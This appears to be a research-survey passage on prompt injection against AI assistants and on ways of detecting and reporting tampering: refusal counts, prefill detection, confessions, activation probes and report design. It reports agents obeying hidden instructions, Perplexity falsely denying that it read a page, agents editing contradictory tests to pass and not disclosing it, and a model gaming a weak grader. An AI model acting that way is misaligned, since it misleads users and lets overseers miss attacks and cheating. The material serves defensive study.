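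A refusal is also different from a warning. In an earlier set of 37,836 runs, a judging model labelled 100 as refusals. The researchers found only 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the injection, 13 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by Claude Haiku 4.5. Other agents stopped because they believed a fake business rule in the attacker's text, lacked permission for a command or ran into a genuine error. Stopping because of a fake rule may be what the attacker wanted.

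In one run, Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it read a file containing a request to open remote access to the computer. In its reasoning, it called this a social engineering attempt and rejected it. But the harness required every response to consist of some reasoning and exactly one command, so the agent had little opportunity to warn a user. The same models might warn more often in an ordinary chat.

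Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test run on 10 and 11 June 2026. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and published a fake review page. The page contained a hidden instruction for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a code to their reply. The testers then gave 12 consumer assistants a link to the page and asked an ordinary shopper's question. Server logs showed that nine of them fetched the page.

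| What the assistant did | Assistants |
|---|---|
| Obeyed the hidden line | Mistral |
| Warned the user about it | Claude, Grok, Kimi |
| Ignored it without a warning | Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE |
| Ignored it and denied having read the page | Perplexity |

Three of the nine assistants gave a warning, which is a much better result than INFUSE would lead us to expect, but the hidden line was deliberately obvious and all but one of the assistants had a single run. Perplexity's result is more instructive. It denied reading the page on both of its runs, even though its suggested follow-up questions repeated the page's content. Only the log, which was kept outside the session, exposed these denials as false, because it had recorded both visits.

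The page's visible text also included an unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated this as fact and four added a caution. DeepSeek questioned the battery claim but did not mention the hidden line, so a model can warn about one kind of manipulation but not another.

### Ignoring an attack without reporting it

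Models may stay silent partly because developers mostly ask them to resist injections rather than report them. In INFUSE, the most effective prompt told agents to follow only the user's task and ignore instructions in files or terminal output. It cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, but it didn't ask the agents to tell anyone about the attack. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh, and relies on the model's judgement in situations that fixed rules would fail to anticipate. A company that wants a warning every time should ask for one explicitly.

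Training can create the same problem. In INFUSE, SecAlign training reduced successful attacks on a large Llama model from 29.6% to 7.8%. But in the email test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the SecAlign model flagged about 1,500 fewer of the 4,300 injections than ordinary Llama. Both models had the same instruction to report injections, so the training is probably the cause. It may have taught the model to ignore outside text altogether.

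A missing alert is a problem even when the attack fails. A fraudster whose first email fails can send a better one tomorrow, and the finance team won't know to expect it.

### Noticing an attack without telling the user

Some models recognise an injection but don't tell the user. In example sessions published by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude either told the user about an instruction hidden in a document or obeyed it without any visible deliberation. Kimi and GPT-5.5 discussed the injection in their reasoning but did not warn the user. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

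*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) measured a similar gap in cheating agents, with no attacker involved. The study gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass every test only by breaking a rule, either by editing the contradictory test or by writing code that treated its case specially.

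Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their attempts. In their reasoning, these three recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in 95% of cases, but they clearly disclosed it to the user in only 27%. A manipulated assistant may have nothing to conceal, unlike these agents, which had broken a rule. The result still shows that a final report can omit a problem the model has already identified. Adding one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated the cheating in all 280 further attempts.

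### Recognising text the model did not write

Someone who can edit a stored conversation can change what the model appears to have written earlier. Developers call this inserted text a prefill, because the model continues from words somebody else filled in. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recognise prefills.

Researchers prepared 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as tea or coffee, and asked each one in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite option, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in the conversation as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether all its earlier content was its own and required it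 to answer immediately, without reasoning.

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions and raised no false alarms on untouched conversations. It did best when the inserted text was in its reasoning and worst when the text was a complete earlier reply. Of the three types of insertion, a complete earlier reply is the closest to a stored record. Four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion.

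Opus 4.5 was much better at detecting tampering when it could reason before answering or received a detailed description of this type of attack. With the strongest prompt, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, while a simpler question that didn't mention such attacks lowered it. In a separate experiment, 14 models continued conversations that contained a replaced reply, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed it out without being asked.

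The researchers also examined the reasons Opus 4.5 gave when it recognised an insertion.

| Reason given | Inserted reasoning | Inserted opening | Inserted earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure or format | 97% | 21% | 3% |
| Style unlike its own | 25% | 77% | 69% |
| Experiences or tastes it doesn't have | 8% | 57% | 44% |
| Contradiction with its later answer | 16% | 12% | 50% |

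When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, it nearly always cited the format, mainly a visible reasoning tag that it rarely uses for casual questions. It was also more likely to detect inserted text that another model had rewritten in its own style. Text that imitated Opus 4.5's replies was harder to detect. An attacker who copies the format and style would therefore probably be detected less often than these rates suggest.

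The lack of false alarms may not hold for longer work either. When Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 records of programming sessions, it disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. In some records, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, and removing the tags substantially changed the model's answers.

In the Northfield case, even perfect recognition of inserted text would not help, because the assistant wrote the false ticket itself, in its usual style and format. If asked whether the ticket was its own work, the assistant would be correct to say yes.

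### What a report or a silence is worth

Suppose attackers tamper with 1% of a company's sessions, and the model reports 35% of those. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in 1% of clean sessions. The 35% is the best of the default rates for Opus 4.5, which measured a different ability, so this is only an illustration. Out of 10,000 sessions, the company would see:

| | Model reports tampering | Model reports nothing | Total |
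|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered sessions | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Clean sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The chance that a reported session really was tampered with is 35 / (35 + 99), or about 26%. The chance for a session with no report is 65 / (65 + 9,801), or about 0.66%. Without any false alarms it would be 0.65%. The general formulas are:

chance after a report = *t* × *d* / (*t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *f*)

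chance after silence = *t* × (1 − *d*) / (*t* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *f*))

Here *t* is the share of sessions that attackers tamper with, *d* is the share of those that the model reports, and *f* is the share of clean sessions with a false alarm. With *t* and *f* both at 1%, the detection rate affects the results as follows:

| Detection rate | Chance of tampering after silence | Chance of tampering after a report |
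|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.92% | 8% |
| 35% | 0.66% | 26% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 49% |

At 35%, silence lowers the risk only from 1% to about two thirds of 1%, so it gives the company little reason to check that session's tickets less carefully. A report raises the risk to about 26%, which justifies an investigation, but nearly three out of four reports would still be false.

The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If the researchers tested all 652 of Opus 4.5's questions without an insertion, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, a session that the model reports as tampered with would have a 41% chance of actually having been tampered with. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't prepare for the question. An attacker who tells the model to deny any manipulation might lower the detection rate in the sessions that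 matter most.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to train honest reporting directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives a second output, the confession, after its main answer. A system message asks the model to:

1. list the instructions and goals that its answer should have met,
2. assess whether the answer met each one, and
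3. describe any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. The score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats in its answer can still earn reward for admitting it.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, it failed to confess 22% of the violations (4.4 ÷ 20), and if it broke them in 60%, it failed to confess about 7%.

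Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and a grader can easily check the confession. Confessing honestly then earns more than lying, as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

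OpenAI tested the idea with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts beside its sentences, and the grader accepted more and more wrong answers. Meanwhile, the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its failures.

This evidence concerns a model's own misconduct, and a manipulated assistant is a harder case. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An assistant that believes the forged phone call hasn't noticed its mistake either, so it could honestly report that it recorded the supplier's change accurately.

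The list of goals might still help. If an injected instruction made the assistant omit a deadline, its confession might include "leave out the deadline" among the instructions it followed. A program could compare that list with the user's request and flag any goal the user never gave. The idea is untested, and it wouldn't catch the forged phone call, which contains no instruction.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about what developers ask but not reveal problems they didn't think to ask about. The model's ordinary reasoning can sometimes reveal those problems. In a first comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, though they did better in some tests. That comparison mostly concerned whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions weren't designed to reveal.

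### Reading the model's activations instead

A probe, like the one Ye and colleagues trained on role tags, reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, instead of relying on the model's own account. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on attacks, instructions and tasks that the probes had not seen. The probes' AUROC scores were between 0.93 and 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5.

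The researchers also tested a method close to asking the model directly. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a question with two possible answers, such as whether a tool result contained an instruction about how to respond, and read the probability the model gave to each answer. For seven of the eight models, the best question they tried scored between 0.84 and 0.95, not far below the probes. For the smallest model, it scored only 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the probe. This method is more demanding than asking an assistant in a chat because it requires access to the model's probabilities and someone has to know which question works best.

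The signal was often present even when the agent gave in to the attack. Sometimes the agent's reasoning never mentioned the risk, and sometimes it did but the agent obeyed anyway. The researchers therefore had the harness add a short passage about resisting injections to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. On one model, Qwen3-8B, this reduced successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the passage at every step worked about as well (3.6%), so most of the protection came from the passage. The probe mainly reduced interference with normal work. The model completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks when the probe triggered the passage and 54.3% when the passage appeared at every step.

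In October, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that such high scores can be misleading. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked sessions, so they differ from the attacks in conversation position and text length as well as in having no injection. A classifier that used only position and length, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.91 to 0.98.

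The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a session without the injection, and with harmless text in its place. They also trained new probes on such examples. The table shows the median across six models of the share of cases the probes flagged, in applications they had seen in training.

| Text the agent had just read | Should the probe flag it? | Usual training | New training |
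|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool result without the injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person, such as "bring your laptop" | No | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its usual formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The usual probes scored real attacks higher than clean versions most of the time, so they detected part of the injection. But at their default setting they raised far too many false alarms for an alert alone to justify action. The new training fixed much of this problem in familiar applications. In unfamiliar ones, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes caught only 58% of the attacks without formatting, while the usual ones caught 95%.

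A stricter threshold makes the new probes more practical. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications. If 1% of tool results contained such attacks, about half of the alerts would be correct, as in the last row of the earlier table on detection rates. That is accurate enough for a first filter that passes suspicious text to a slower check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. They did not test attackers who design text to fool the probe.

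Another method translates the model's internal state into words. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) applied it to Gemma-3, an open model, on medical cases. In one attack, an injection made the model leave out signs of disease. A judging model that couldn't see the input detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases when it read the description of the internal state, but in only 2 of 50 when it read the answer. It raised almost no false alarms on clean cases. In one case, the answer gave general reassurance, while the description referred to "summarizing all information positively". These results are unusually direct evidence about a false record, because a patient's doctor would see only the reassuring answer. However, they come from a single model, and the same attack was somewhat easier to detect from the answer when the cases used images.

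All of these methods need access to a model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have. A company could run a small open model beside the commercial one and probe that instead. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' sessions as those models' own probes. But these probes were trained to detect injected instructions, and a supplier's email that says only that a colleague confirmed the change on Tuesday contains no instruction.

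### What a useful report contains

If the model answered only "yes, something tried to manipulate me," the manufacturer would still have to search forty emails and would not know which of five tickets to trust. The answer is more useful if it identifies the suspicious text and everything that text may have affected. The model can point to a passage, but the harness has more reliable records of where the text came from and who received the results.

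| Part of the report | Northfield example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The email, its sender and the suspicious sentence | The model quotes the sentence and the harness adds the email's identifier |
| Reason for suspicion | An outsider asked the assistant to record a phone call | The model |
| Affected claims | "Confirmed by phone" and the new account number | The model, with a program to find other copies |
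| Recipients | The finance queue and the stored supplier note | The harness |
| Checks so far | Nobody has called Northfield | The person who investigates |

The harness should send the assistant's report of tampering to a person, or to a log that the session can't edit. If the assistant writes the report only in the ticket, a later summary may omit it, and further instructions from the attacker could make the assistant delete it. Sending the report elsewhere protects it only after the assistant has made it, and an attacker could make the assistant skip the question. The harness should therefore ask at fixed points whether the session has been tampered with, and record each answer.

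The best time to ask is probably just after the assistant has read something from outside and before it writes the ticket. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the internal signs of an injection were strongest just before the model began its response and weaker after it had written a tool call. But asking then can reveal only that the assistant has read an attack, since *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that agents decide whether to follow an injection later, while they reason. A second question, once the ticket is finished, could cover what the assistant did. Even a late report would let somebody investigate what would otherwise remain a "covert success", as Lee and colleagues call it.

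Attackers can also exploit a system that reacts too strongly. A competitor could send text designed to make the assistant report Northfield's genuine emails as manipulation, and an automatic block would then stop real invoices. A report should therefore pause only the affected payment until someone has phoned the supplier on the number in the company's own register. The company then loses only a few minutes to a false alarm. If the call confirms the fraud, investigators can start from the identifiers in the report to withdraw the false records.
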